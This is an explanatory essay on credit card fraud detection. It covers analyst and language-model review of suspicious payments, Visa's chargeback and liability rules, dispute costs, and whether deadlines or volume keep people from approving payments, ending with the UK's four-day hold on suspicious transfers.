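An analyst has hours rather than seconds, but delay still costs money because thieves use stolen cards repeatedly. Staff using the system studied in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* blocked only 1 percent of fraudulent cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30 percent within a day. They needed a week to ten days to block most of the cards.

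Within a day of the first fraud, more than 90 percent of these cards had at least one more payment, and about 70 percent had at least three. Since 70 percent of the cards were still unblocked after a day, at least 40 percent must have been unblocked and had three or more later payments. Some of the later payments may have come from the real cardholders, but many followed the first fraud very quickly. This fits the experience of fraud specialists, who say thieves try to spend as much as possible in a short time.

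Payments made after the approved one can help software rank alerts by urgency. If a customer's card is used to buy a meal abroad, the payment may look like theft. A hotel bill and a train ticket in the same country would suggest that the customer is traveling, while a quick series of purchases might make theft a more likely explanation.

Researchers built a network that reads the payments before and after a suspicious one. On a dataset of more than 30 million transactions, it detected fraud better than a similar network that used only earlier payments. It can't help with the original authorization, because the later payments haven't happened yet, but it is useful for alerts already waiting for an analyst. Deliberately delaying a review to collect more evidence would give a thief more time to spend.

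#### Card-number testing

Criminals can use a program to test a large batch of stolen card numbers quickly, which can leave less time to stop a theft.

Suppose the program tests one number a second and one in 20 works. After an hour, the criminals have tested 3,600 numbers and found 180 usable cards, which they can immediately use for larger purchases or sell. At six minutes per card, one analyst would need 18 hours to check those 180 cards.

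The tests are also hard to recognize one card at a time, because each card may show only a single $1 payment. The pattern is much clearer at the merchant, where thousands of unfamiliar cards suddenly appear and most of their payments fail. Software can limit attempts from the same device or at the same merchant. An analyst who notices the attack can write one rule that stops thousands of further tests. The issuer can block the cards that passed the test, before the criminals use them for larger purchases.

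### Manual review before shipping

Even after the issuer approves a payment, an online merchant can cancel a suspicious order before shipping it and keep the goods.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes how a large online retailer checked orders for fraud after payment approval in 2019. Software scored each order from 0 to 1,000. It automatically approved orders below 500, which were 82.1 percent of the total, and rejected the riskiest 3.2 percent. Most of the remaining 14.7 percent went to analysts.

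The analysts could see the goods, the billing and shipping addresses, the buyer's device and approximate location, and the history of the card or account. They could approve the order, reject it, or pass it to a senior analyst, who might contact the customer. Given the software's score, analysts approved 81 percent of a sample of these orders. If they approved the same share in their daily work, about 12 percent of all the retailer's orders would go through after a manual review. That 12 percent figure could be very different at other merchants.

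### What analysts add

Amarasinghe and colleagues used orders from this retailer to test whether scores and explanations help analysts. Three professional analysts reviewed 500 orders under each condition, and about 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent. The explanations listed the six features that most affected the score. The researchers tried three standard methods of producing the explanations and gave analysts lists of irrelevant details, such as the last digits of an internet address.

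| What analysts saw | Average time | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Genuine orders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 79 seconds | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% |
| Order details and score | 51 seconds | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% |
| Order details, score and a standard explanation | 58 to 67 seconds | 80.9% to 83.2% | 38.4% to 40.5% | 8.0% to 12.1% |
| Order details, score and irrelevant explanation | 62 seconds | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% |

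The score helped analysts work faster and refuse fewer genuine orders. Analysts also referred fewer cases to senior staff. The researchers counted each referral as an extra ten minutes, so the drop in referrals would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Explanations slowed the analysts down again without measurably improving their decisions, but they did make the analysts more confident. Analysts were sure of 24 percent of their decisions when they saw only the score, compared with 27 to 36 percent when they also saw a standard explanation.

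Accuracy alone is again misleading. Approving every order would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were on average, but it would have let every fraud through. The researchers assumed that a missed fraud costs the merchant three times the order's value and that a wrong refusal costs 0.8 times its value on average, including possible lost future sales.

On those assumptions, approving every $100 order in the sample would cost the merchant an average of $45 per order. The analysts' decisions would reduce that to about $31 if fraudulent and genuine orders were equally large, so a review lasting under a minute would save about $14. The saving is this large because the software has already selected a group of orders in which fraud is far more common than in ordinary payments.

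The experiment involved only three analysts. All of them worked first without the score, then with it, and finally with explanations, so practice may explain some of the improvement in speed.

A previous experiment at the same retailer gave a different result. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), analysts were right 62 percent of the time with order details alone, 51 percent with the score, and 57 to 60 percent with explanations. The later experiment is a better guide to their ordinary work because half the orders in the earlier test were fraudulent, far more than analysts would normally see, and they could not pass difficult cases to senior staff.

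#### Choosing an analyst for each case

When analysts have different strengths, sending each case to the person most likely to judge it correctly may not produce the best results overall. Suppose two analysts each have time for one case:

| Analyst | Chance of judging an account takeover correctly | Chance of judging a stolen card number correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 80% |
| Ben | 85% | 60% |

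Ana is better than Ben at both kinds of case. If she takes the account takeover and he takes the stolen number, they can expect 1.55 correct decisions between them. If they swap, they can expect 1.65, because Ben is much weaker on stolen numbers.

*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that makes this kind of choice for a whole team. One model estimates the chance that a payment is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. The system then divides the cases among the analysts and the software to minimize the expected cost of mistakes, without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle. It can learn from past cases that only one analyst reviewed, which matters because companies rarely pay several people to judge the same payment.

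In tests on fraud cases, the system reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 percent compared with other methods, but the nine analysts on each team were simulated. Real analysts get tired, learn and change their habits, so a company would have to keep updating its estimates of their accuracy.

### Automating the review

Better scoring can remove much of the need for manual review. Raise, a gift card exchange, used to review as many as 18 percent of its orders by hand but now reviews 0.25 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Raise Cuts Chargebacks 45% and Nearly Ends Manual Fraud Reviews* (2026). The reviews took more than 10,000 hours a year, about the work of five or six full-time employees, and kept customers waiting.

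Raise made this change with Sardine, a fraud detection software company that adjusted Raise's rules and built models for it. Chargebacks, one measure of fraud, also fell over three years, from 0.53 to 0.29 percent. But the figures don't include how many genuine buyers the software refuses, and a merchant can reduce both reviews and chargebacks by declining more orders.

#### A language model as investigator

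Language models can also do some of the investigation itself. Shuster and colleagues built the Fraud Investigation Assistant (FIA), which divides a case among several programs, or agents, that use an OpenAI language model. Suppose a payment took place 500 miles from the cardholder's home:

1. A coordinating agent decides what to check, such as where the cardholder has shopped in the past week.
2. A coding agent writes and runs a program that finds those payments and draws a map.
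3. A vision agent examines the map and may find one group of payments near the cardholder's home and another near the suspicious payment.
4. The coordinating agent decides whether this is enough evidence or whether to investigate further.
5. When the investigation ends, another agent writes a report, and a final agent classifies the payment as genuine or fraudulent.

FIA took six or seven steps on average and processed between 210,000 and 255,000 tokens per case. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each case would cost 21 to 26 cents, compared with $1.67 for five minutes of an analyst's time at $20 an hour.

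Shuster and colleagues tested FIA on 250 fraudulent and 250 genuine payments from each of two artificial datasets. On one dataset, FIA caught 246 of the frauds and wrongly flagged six genuine payments.

At the same error rates, about 88 percent of FIA's warnings would be correct in a queue where 15 percent of cases were fraudulent, but fewer than 1 percent would be correct if it examined all payments and one in 7,000 was fraudulent. FIA is therefore better suited to investigating alerts than to replacing the fraud score.

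FIA also investigated the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, with the least certain scores from a conventional model. This raised the share of all fraud caught from 68.0 to 74.3 percent on one dataset and from 68.7 to 79.0 percent on the other. The gain is large for so few investigations, but artificial fraud may be easier to recognize than real fraud. Other language models, rather than professional analysts, judged the quality of the evidence in FIA's reports.

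Other designs leave more of the work to people. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), a conventional model scores cases, a language model then investigates a limited number of them, and unclear cases can go to a person. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) reviews such systems and finds that they differ mainly in how much authority the language model has before a person reviews the case.

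#### Review within seconds

A language model may also be able to review a doubtful payment before it goes through. In *SR-Fraud*, a system built at the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, a language model compares the payment with the customer's recent activity and rates its risk from 1 to 5. The best-performing model took 1.45 seconds on average, well within the ten seconds that Visa allows issuers in most of the world. However, about one payment in ten took two seconds or longer, which would miss Stripe's deadline.

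The system did particularly well when fraudsters suddenly began a new attack involving 206 small payments. It caught 32.5 percentage points more of them than a boosted tree model that engineers periodically retrained. The tree model had not yet learned from examples of the attack, while the language model could recognize unusual behavior without them.

Once a week, another language model reviews mistakes whose outcomes are now known and suggests new rules. A conventional program tests these rules on past payments and accepts only those that the evidence supports. When language models instead used written notes about past mistakes, without any test of the conclusions, they blocked between 15 and 41 percent of payments in a sample where only 5 percent were fraudulent.

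## Chargebacks and who pays for a wrong approval

When neither software nor an analyst stops a fraudulent payment, the cardholder can dispute it, and a chargeback can then pass the loss to the merchant. Visa gives an issuer up to 120 days to file a fraud dispute, and a fully contested case can last more than six months. The cardholder usually gets the money back, which makes an occasional wrong approval easier to accept. If the issuer declines a genuine payment, the customer has no equivalent remedy.

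### One disputed $200 purchase

Suppose a thief uses a stolen card number to buy $200 headphones online. The merchant ships them that day, and three weeks later the cardholder sees an unfamiliar charge. In a dispute, as Visa defines it, the issuer reverses the payment to the acquirer, which usually reverses it to the merchant. Under Visa's April 2024 rulebook, the case works as follows:

1. The cardholder tells the issuer that they did not make the purchase.
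2. If the issuer has already billed the $200, it credits the cardholder. On most American debit cards it must do so within five business days of the report, unless it needs to investigate further. Holders of Visa Infinite, a premium card, get the credit immediately.
3. The issuer certifies that the cardholder denies making or authorizing the purchase, and files the dispute. The $200 goes back to the issuer.
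4. The merchant accepts the loss or sends evidence through its acquirer.
5. If the evidence is of a kind that Visa recognizes, the issuer must go over it with the cardholder. It then takes the loss itself or explains why the cardholder still disputes the purchase.
6. If the two sides still disagree, the acquirer can ask Visa for a ruling, known as arbitration. Visa can assign the whole loss to one side or divide it.

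| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Issuer files the dispute | 120 days after the processing date of the purchase |
| Acquirer contests it | 30 days |
| Issuer answers | 30 days |
| Acquirer asks for a ruling | 10 days |
| Losing side appeals | 60 days after notice of the ruling, for disputes of at least $5,000 |

If both sides used all their time, 190 days would pass before the case reached arbitration. A side that misses its deadline to respond loses the case. Nobody can appeal a ruling on the headphones, because $200 is far below the minimum for an appeal. Appealing a larger case also requires new evidence.

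Few $200 disputes are worth taking to a ruling. According to Chargeflow's *Stop BFCM chargebacks before they ship*, a vendor's guide for merchants, Visa has charged the loser $600 per ruling since April 2025. A merchant that has already lost the $200 would recover it by winning and pay $600 by losing, so going ahead makes financial sense only if its chance of winning is above 75 percent.

In Mastercard's process, the merchant first has 72 hours to settle the dispute with the cardholder, according to ServiceNow's software manual *Chargeback in Mastercard transaction disputes*. If that fails, the chargeback goes ahead and the merchant can contest it.

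Cardholders can also dispute payments they did make, for example when goods arrive broken. Visa's 120-day limit can then run from the day the goods arrived, up to 540 days after the purchase. The cardholder must first try to settle the problem with the merchant, and usually return the goods.

#### What the merchant can prove

A merchant can defend itself by showing that the same customer has bought from it before. Under the 2024 rules, it needs two earlier purchases on the card that were made 121 to 365 days before the dispute and that nobody reported as fraud. At least two details, such as the delivery address, customer login, device or IP address, must match the disputed purchase, and one of them must be the device or IP address.

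If the headphones were ordered from the cardholder's usual laptop and sent to the cardholder's usual address, the buyer probably wasn't a stranger. The same details would match if the cardholder's teenage son placed the order without asking. Visa has updated these requirements for disputes processed from October 24, 2026, according to RapidCents, a payments company.

### Who bears the loss

When a fraudulent purchase is approved, the merchant normally pays for it if it accepted a card number without further proof of who was buying. In general, the network rules put the loss on the side that did not use the stronger check available.

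| How the fraud happened | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|
| Online, with no authentication | Merchant |
| Online, after the issuer authenticated the buyer through 3-D Secure | Issuer |
| Online, when the merchant tried 3-D Secure and received only proof of the attempt | Issuer |
| In a shop, with a counterfeit of a chip card, at a terminal that cannot read chips | Merchant |
| In a shop, with a counterfeit card, at a terminal that can read chips | Issuer |
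| Merchant skipped a required authorization or ignored a decline | Merchant |

In these cases the acquirer owes the money to the issuer and recovers it from the merchant. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer is left with the loss.

The chip rule covers only counterfeit cards for American domestic payments, but in Canada, Europe and Latin America it also covers most lost and stolen cards. If a merchant completes a sale after a decline, the issuer has 75 days to file a dispute and must have suffered a loss itself, whereas in a fraud dispute the cardholder must have suffered the loss.

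An issuer can lose its claim against the merchant through its own carelessness. If it reports fraud on a card and then approves another payment on that card, it cannot file an online fraud dispute over that payment. It can also lose the right to dispute a payment if it approved the payment with an incorrect security code. Visa also bars further disputes of this kind once an issuer has filed more than 35 on one account within 120 days.

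An issuer cannot use the online fraud dispute for a payment it reports as a scam, in which a criminal manipulated the cardholder into paying. The issuer or the cardholder then bears the loss, unless another kind of dispute applies, such as one for goods that never arrived.

#### The cardholder's share

United States law limits how much of a fraud loss an issuer can pass on to its customer. The maximum for unauthorized use of a credit card is $50. For a lost or stolen debit card, it is $50 if the customer reports the card missing within two business days of finding out, and $500 after that. A customer who doesn't report a theft within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it can be liable without limit for later thefts that a report would have prevented. Under Visa's zero-liability policy, the cardholder generally doesn't pay even the $50.

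In the EU, the Payment Services Directive of 2015 generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized payments to €50. The cardholder pays nothing if they could not have noticed the theft before the payment, or if the issuer did not require strong authentication. The limit does not apply to a cardholder who commits fraud, and may not apply to one who is grossly negligent. The issuer must normally refund an unauthorized payment by the end of the next business day.

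European cardholders have up to 13 months to report such a payment. If the cardholder first notices the charge for the headphones after six months, the issuer may still owe a refund, even though Visa's 120-day limit for claiming the money from the merchant has passed.

### How many disputes there are and what they cost

Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2019, according to Visa's April 2026 announcement of new dispute services. That is about one for every 2,400 payments on its network. The number of payments grew faster, from about 138 billion in fiscal 2019 to 257.5 billion in fiscal 2025, so the share of payments disputed fell by roughly a quarter.

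Mastercard's *Chargebacks* (2026), produced by Javelin Strategy & Research and sponsored by Mastercard, cites Mastercard's figure of $34 billion for the value of chargebacks in 2025. This is close to the Nilson Report's estimate of worldwide card fraud for 2024, but the two figures measure different things, because chargebacks include complaints about broken or missing goods and many frauds never lead to a chargeback.

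Javelin surveyed 200 American online and subscription merchants, each with at least $100 million in annual revenue. They reported spending an average of $128 on each chargeback, $82 of it on their own staff and systems and $46 on fees to other companies. If the headphones cost the merchant $180, the fraud costs it about $308. At a profit of $20 a pair, the merchant must sell more than 15 other pairs to recover the loss.

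Visa also charges American merchants for delay in handling disputes. Chargebacks911's *Visa Rule Changes* lists no fee for accepting a dispute within ten days, $3 for accepting it in the last five days of the 30-day period, and $7 for not responding at all. American issuers owe $5 for each dispute above 150 percent of the regional average for their sales, according to Chargebacks911's *Visa Chargeback Rules*.

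Many disputes might be avoidable. In Javelin's research for Mastercard, only 25 percent of customers with a dispute contacted the merchant first, and merchants settled 75 percent of those cases, most often by answering a question. Javelin concludes that chargebacks and related inquiries could fall by 50 to 60 percent if every customer contacted the merchant first. That estimate is probably too high, because customers with simple problems are more likely to contact the merchant, while fraud victims have little reason to contact one they have never dealt with.

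#### How many claims are false

SeamlessChex, a payments company, estimates in a guide that friendly fraud accounts for roughly 75 percent of all disputes. It attributes the number to Visa but gives no method. The guide is a weak source because its thresholds for Visa's monitoring program conflict with Visa's own.

Javelin counts a dispute as friendly fraud both when the customer is trying to avoid paying and when the customer doesn't recognize a genuine purchase. Even if the 75 percent figure were correct under such a definition, it would not mean that three-quarters of disputing customers were lying.

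Consumers win almost 90 percent of disputes, according to Javelin, but a win doesn't prove that the dispute was legitimate, because issuers have commercial reasons to side with their customers. Of the American issuers Javelin surveyed, 67 percent saw customers use their cards more after winning a fraud dispute. One in five financial institutions doesn't track how many payments each customer disputes, most often because it doesn't want to inconvenience customers. Those institutions would struggle to notice someone who disputes a genuine purchase every month.

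### Visa's monitoring program

Visa penalizes acquirers and merchants with unusually many frauds and disputes. Visa (2025) describes the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program, which replaced separate programs for fraud and disputes. Each month it calculates this ratio for payments made without the card present:

(fraud reports + disputes) / settled payments

| Who | Level | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Acquirer | Above standard | 0.5% to under 0.7% |
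| Acquirer | Excessive | 0.7% or more |
| Merchant, most regions, before April 2026 | Excessive | 2.2% or more |
| Merchant, most regions, from April 2026 | Excessive | 1.5% or more |

In most regions the program covers only acquirers and merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. A merchant over the limit pays $8 for each report or dispute, and an above-standard acquirer pays $4, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a help page from the payment processor Checkout.com. Visa charges nothing the first time in 12 months.

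One fraudulent payment can count twice, because the issuer may both report the fraud and file a dispute. If a merchant has 100,000 online Visa payments a month, and issuers both report and dispute all 800 fraudulent ones, the total is 1,600 and the ratio is 1.6 percent, although only 0.8 percent of the payments were fraudulent. After the first time, the merchant would owe $12,800 for the month.

The merchant can lower its ratio by settling complaints before they become formal disputes, or by proving that the same customer bought from it before. It can also refuse more doubtful orders, which may shut out honest buyers, since Visa's ratio rises when a merchant accepts a fraud but not when it turns away a genuine customer. An acquirer has a similar reason to drop a merchant with many disputes, because the acquirer's own limit is lower and covers all its merchants together.

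### Why reversal makes fast approval tolerable

An issuer can let software approve a payment in a fraction of a second partly because a mistake costs a limited amount of money that someone can repay later. A cardholder who finds a fraudulent $200 charge does not have to catch the thief or sue the merchant to get the money back. The issuer also knows roughly what its mistakes will cost, so it can account for that cost when it sets its thresholds.

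Correcting mistakes afterward is also cheaper than checking every payment beforehand. Javelin's figure of $128 per chargeback is equivalent to about 5 cents per payment, at one dispute per 2,400 payments. A 30-second review would cost about 17 cents per payment. The comparison is rough because the 5 cents leaves out issuers' costs and is based on large online merchants, whose disputes may be unusually expensive. Reviewers also couldn't prevent disputes about late deliveries or faulty goods.

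A chargeback refunds the cardholder, but the thief still has the headphones. The network rules only determine who pays for them. The chargeback doesn't reduce the combined loss to the merchant, issuer and cardholder, and handling the dispute adds to it.

Merchants also pay for the issuer's wrong approvals. The issuer's software approved the headphones purchase, and the merchant shipped the headphones after the approval. One defense of this arrangement is that the merchant chose not to use 3-D Secure and could see the delivery address, which the issuer often can't. But the issuer knows far more about how the cardholder usually spends, and it has less reason to use that knowledge carefully when the merchant will pay. The arrangement is easier to justify for a large retailer with its own fraud team than for a small shop that relies on the issuer's decision.

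A victim who never notices a fraud gets nothing back. An issuer needs the cardholder's denial to file a fraud dispute, so a thief who takes small amounts may go undetected. Suppose a criminal charges $9 a month to a stolen card number and the cardholder notices after a year. Visa's deadline lets the issuer dispute about four of the 12 payments, or $36 of the $108. The issuer may refund the other $72 at its own expense, and may be legally required to, but only if the cardholder asks.

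Repayment can also come too late to prevent other harm. If a thief takes $200 from a current account the day before the rent is due, a credit five business days later will not stop the rent payment from failing.

### No chargeback for a wrong decline

Visa's rules allow a dispute only after the merchant has presented a payment for collection. Except in disputes about authorization, the cardholder must also have lost money, for example because of an incorrect charge. A declined payment is never presented for collection, and there is no money to return.

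The cardholder may still lose money when an issuer wrongly declines a purchase. Suppose the issuer declines a $200 plane ticket in the evening, and the fare rises to $320 by morning. The cardholder is $120 worse off but has no charge to dispute. If the issuer had instead approved a fraudulent $120 charge, the cardholder would probably have recovered all of it.

A declined customer can often confirm the purchase and try again, or use another card, but neither helps once a ticket has sold out. In the EU, a payment provider that refuses a payment must generally tell the customer and, where possible, give the reason. The customer may also have the right to ask for a person to reconsider an automated decision, but neither right entitles them to the extra cost of a more expensive replacement ticket. A British customer can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can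 order compensation for financial loss and inconvenience. The customer has to show that the bank treated them unfairly, and the bank can reasonably argue that a cautious fraud check was fair even if its result was wrong.

The harm from refusing genuine payments is also poorly counted. Visa can count disputes because each one leaves a record, and it enforces fraud reporting. After a third failure to report fraud properly, an issuer faces a charge of at least $25,000 and loses some of its dispute rights for 90 days. There appears to be no comparable public count of the genuine payments that issuers refuse, only survey estimates such as Javelin's $118 billion from 2015.

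Issuers could partially count false declines using records they already have. When a cardholder replies to a text message to confirm a declined purchase, the issuer learns that the decline was wrong. Publishing the number of these replies would give a minimum for false declines, though it would miss customers who paid with another card instead. It would also miss most of the lasting harm, because nobody follows up with customers such as a traveler who couldn't pay for a hotel.

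### What software and staff do in disputes

Most stages of a dispute now involve software. Customers can often file one by pressing a button in a banking app. Merchants can use Visa's Rapid Dispute Resolution to refund certain cases automatically, before they become formal disputes. Many issuers are adding AI tools to their older rules so they can handle more disputes without hiring, according to Javelin's report for Mastercard.

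The tools in Visa's April 2026 announcement are at different stages:

| Tool | What it does | Availability given in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute Recovery Manager | Writes merchants' replies with generative AI and predicts their chance of winning | In pilot, to expand in late 2026 |
| Dispute Intelligence | Uses Visa's payment and dispute data to advise staff on each case | Available |
| Dispute Doc Analyzer, for issuers | Summarizes merchants' documents | From late April 2026 |
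| Dispute Doc Analyzer, for acquirers | Fills in response forms for merchants | Available |

Visa did not publish how often these tools are right or what share of disputes they settle without a person. It presents Dispute Intelligence and the issuers' document summaries as help for the employees who decide disputes.

Staff still decide many contested cases. In the Mastercard process that ServiceNow describes, an employee reads the merchant's documents and either accepts them or escalates the dispute. Javelin reports that automation lets issuers reserve staff time for complex and expensive disputes. An issuer may refund a good customer's small claim as a courtesy, without pursuing the merchant.

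Issuers could have people review every dispute. At 15 minutes each, Visa's 106 million disputes would take about 14,700 full-time employees and cost roughly $530 million a year at $20 an hour, or $5 per dispute. Reviewing each of Visa's 257.5 billion payments in fiscal 2025 for 30 seconds would take about 1.2 million full-time employees. Disputes also have much longer deadlines than authorizations, since an issuer has 30 days to consider a merchant's evidence.

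The new tools could still weaken this review. If a merchant's software writes a persuasive reply and the issuer's software summarizes it, the employee may see only the summary. The delivery record and the device data are better evidence, and an employee can check both in a few minutes.

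## Whether time or volume rules out human approval

Unlike disputes, authorizations are both numerous and urgent, and either fact alone would stop people from approving every payment. Reviewing most payments would cost more than the fraud it prevented, so issuers would leave them to software even if buyers could wait. A few payments are suspicious enough to be worth reviewing, but the deadline is too short for a person to do it. British banks may hold suspicious bank transfers for up to four business days, which gives some idea of what would happen if there were more time.

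### Two arguments with different conclusions

The latency constraint supports this argument:

1. A useful review takes a person minutes, for example to call the cardholder.
2. On Visa's network the issuer must answer within ten seconds, or five in Europe.
3. Therefore no person can usefully review a payment before the issuer answers.

The volume constraint supports another:

1. A 30-second review costs about 17 cents, while the expected fraud on an average payment is about 3 cents.
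2. Issuers will not pay for reviews that cost more than they save.
3. Therefore issuers will not have people review every payment.

If the argument from time is correct, people cannot review any payments, which rules out human approval entirely. The argument from volume implies only that people will not review every payment. It does not rule out having a person approve some of them, such as the riskiest.

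### What it means for a limit to bind

In ordinary speech, a limit "binds" if it is enough to prevent something, but economists say a constraint binds if loosening it would change the outcome.

Suppose a truck is too tall and too heavy for a bridge. Either limit is enough to stop it, so it can't cross unless someone both raises the clearance and strengthens the roadway. In the economist's sense, neither limit binds, because loosening just one changes nothing. Someone who raised only the clearance and saw that the truck still couldn't cross might wrongly conclude that its height had never mattered.

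Time and volume each rule out human approval of every card payment on their own. The deadline is too short for a person to review a payment, and there are so many payments that reviewing them all would cost too much.

The answer changes if the question is how many payments people review. Let *a* be the share of payments that can wait for a person, and *b* the share for which a review is worth its cost. The share that people review before approval, *h*, cannot exceed the smaller of the two:

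*h* ≤ min(*a*, *b*)

The table's figure of 1 percent for payments worth reviewing is an assumption. The true share depends on how well the fraud score separates fraud from genuine purchases.

| Situation | Payments that can wait | Payments worth reviewing | Most that people would review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's deadline and costs | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| An hour to decide, today's costs | 100% | 1% | 1% |
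| Today's deadline, free and accurate reviewers | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| An hour to decide, free and accurate reviewers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On these assumptions, time, not cost, limits human approval today. If issuers had an hour to decide, cost would become the limit. The extra time would have to be substantial, because an analyst could not call anyone in eleven seconds any more than in ten.

### Three thought experiments

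#### The same volume, with an hour to decide

Suppose Visa's network carried the same 281 billion payments a year but issuers had an hour to answer each one. If every answer took the full hour, about 32 million payments would be waiting at any moment.

Issuers would need fewer people on standby for busy moments, but reviewing an average payment would still cost more than the fraud it could prevent. Issuers would therefore let software decide on an $80 grocery purchase and have a person look into a $50,000 watch purchase.

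#### The same deadline, with one payment a day

Suppose an issuer receives one payment a day, at an unpredictable time, and has ten seconds to answer. Somebody must watch the screen day and night. At $20 an hour, that costs $480 per payment, far more than a review costs at a busy issuer, because the staff are idle almost all day.

The employee could press a button in time but not call the cardholder. With only one customer, however, the employee could prepare. If they already knew the customer was in Paris to buy a wedding dress, ten seconds would be enough to approve the purchase sensibly.

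The short deadline is therefore a weaker argument against human approval than it looks. It prevents a person from investigating after the request arrives, but not from using what they already know. A real issuer handles too many payments for any employee to know every customer's plans, which makes the deadline much harder for people to meet. Software avoids this difficulty because it can keep a profile of every card.

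#### An hour to decide, with only the suspicious 1 percent to review

Finally, suppose issuers have an hour to decide and send only the most suspicious 1 percent of payments to human reviewers. If half of all fraud losses fall in this group, the expected loss on each payment in it is about $1.48. A two-minute review would cost 67 cents, leaving a gain of up to 81 cents per payment reviewed. Across Visa's network, this would take about 52,000 full-time employees, or fewer than four per financial institution on average.

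Issuers could afford human approval here, but genuine customers would have to wait. If each lost genuine payment costs the issuer $5, the gain from human approval disappears once about one in six of these customers gives up. Issuers would probably ask the cardholder to confirm the payment first, and send the case to an employee only if the cardholder did not answer or seemed to be following a criminal's instructions.

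Even with an hour to decide, then, people would probably approve well under 1 percent of payments. But these would include many of the payments where human judgment could help, and today's deadline leaves no time for a person to approve any of them.

### Objections

The card networks chose the deadline and could extend it, so it doesn't prove that human approval is impossible. This argument holds for goods that ship the next day, but it is weaker for a supermarket, where a network that made shoppers wait several minutes would lose them to cash or a faster rival. An individual issuer has to meet the deadline regardless of why it was set.

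The other limit, called "volume", is really one of cost, since even a small issuer would lose money by reviewing every payment. If the average payment were $5,000 instead of $46 and the fraud rate stayed the same, the expected loss would be about $3.20 per payment, and a 30-second review could pay for itself even on 281 billion payments. The obstacle is therefore the small amount at stake in each decision. The number of payments still matters in practice, because it determines how many reviewers issuers would have to find and train, and how well those reviewers could know the customers.

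Imagining an hour's wait with the same number of payments is also artificial, because fast approval is part of the reason there are so many. Few people would buy coffee by card if approval took an hour. Slower approval would drive away small purchases first, leaving larger ones that are more worth reviewing. The 1960s system was similar, in that merchants telephoned only about purchases above the floor limit. The time and volume limits are therefore not independent, since a longer deadline would eventually reduce the volume and with it the cost of human review.

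Perhaps software would have replaced people anyway because it is more accurate. American Express's early tests suggested this but did not prove it. The accuracy argument is probably right for ordinary payments, since a person looking at the same data as the software has little to add. In a doubtful case, a person can get new information by calling the customer and asking follow-up questions. Some online merchants still have people review doubtful orders in the time available before shipping.

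Cheaper AI reviewers could remove the cost limit. The automated investigator described earlier would cost an estimated 21 to 26 cents per case, so a 90 percent fall in price would bring it below the 3 cents at stake in an average payment. Time would then be the only obstacle, because a slow investigation would still miss the deadline. But some language models already review a payment in under two seconds on average. If AI reviewers overcome both limits, every payment could be reviewed in detail by an AI rather than a person.

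### Holds on suspicious bank transfers

Bank transfers allow a rough test of the third thought experiment. Unlike a card payment, which the merchant requests, a transfer starts when the account holder tells their own bank to send the money. In authorized push payment fraud, criminals trick the account holder into making the transfer.

HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) counts over 230,000 such scams in the UK in 2023, with losses of £459.7 million, or about £2,000 per scam. It reports that 98 percent of this fraud took place over Faster Payments, which moves money between British accounts almost instantly.

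The law allowed banks to take longer, until the end of the next business day for most transfers, so a bank that suspected fraud already had about a day to call its customer. The government considered this too short to "break the spell" of complex scams, such as those in which the victim believes they are in a relationship with the criminal or making a good investment, and it wanted banks to have more time.

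#### How the UK's four-day hold works

Since October 30, 2024, HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) has allowed longer holds on transfers in sterling within the UK. Suppose a customer orders a £5,000 transfer on a Monday:

1. By the end of Tuesday, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the customer has committed fraud. Otherwise it cannot use the longer hold.
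2. By the same deadline, it must normally tell the customer about the delay, the reason for it, and any information it needs.
3. It may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help, such as the police or the recipient's bank.
4. It must release the money as soon as it has established that it should do so. It has until the end of Friday, the fourth business day after the order, to release or refuse the transfer.
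5. It must cover any interest or charges that the delay causes, even if the transfer turns out to be a scam.

The bank doesn't have to compensate the customer for a missed investment gain. Card payments are outside the rule because the merchant initiates them.

The regulations don't require a person to make the decision. But the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says banks will probably need staff whom customers can reach in real time, in a branch or by telephone. It also warns that a payment that is unusual for a customer is not necessarily suspicious. The customer may have a good reason for it, so the bank should start by making enquiries.

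Banks told the FCA that some customers trust the criminal so much that they will send the money through another bank if the first one refuses. The FCA therefore confirmed that the rules do not stop a bank from trying to talk the customer out of the transfer. Checking whether the customer ordered the transfer takes a minute, but an employee may need days to persuade the customer not to make it.

According to PYMNTS's *Fraud Trends Put Fragmented Defenses Under Pressure* (2026), 43 percent of scam victims pay within an hour, while a substantial share of scams develop over weeks. An hour's delay could give a rushed victim time to think, but it is less likely to change the mind of someone who has spent months talking to the criminal.

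#### How many transfers raise suspicion

The Regulatory Policy Committee examines the British government's estimates of the effects of new rules. In *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), it puts the number of payments that raise a potential fraud alert at between 2.7 million and 16.4 million, or 0.04 to 0.24 percent of the total. The government's best estimate was 0.12 percent, or about 8 million payments.

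If that is an annual figure and each alert took an employee 15 minutes, the work would require about 1,100 full-time staff. At £16 an hour, each alert would cost £4 to handle. If the alerts included a fifth of the £460 million lost to scams in 2023, the average loss would be about £11.50 per alert. The calls would then cover their cost if they prevented a little over a third of those losses.

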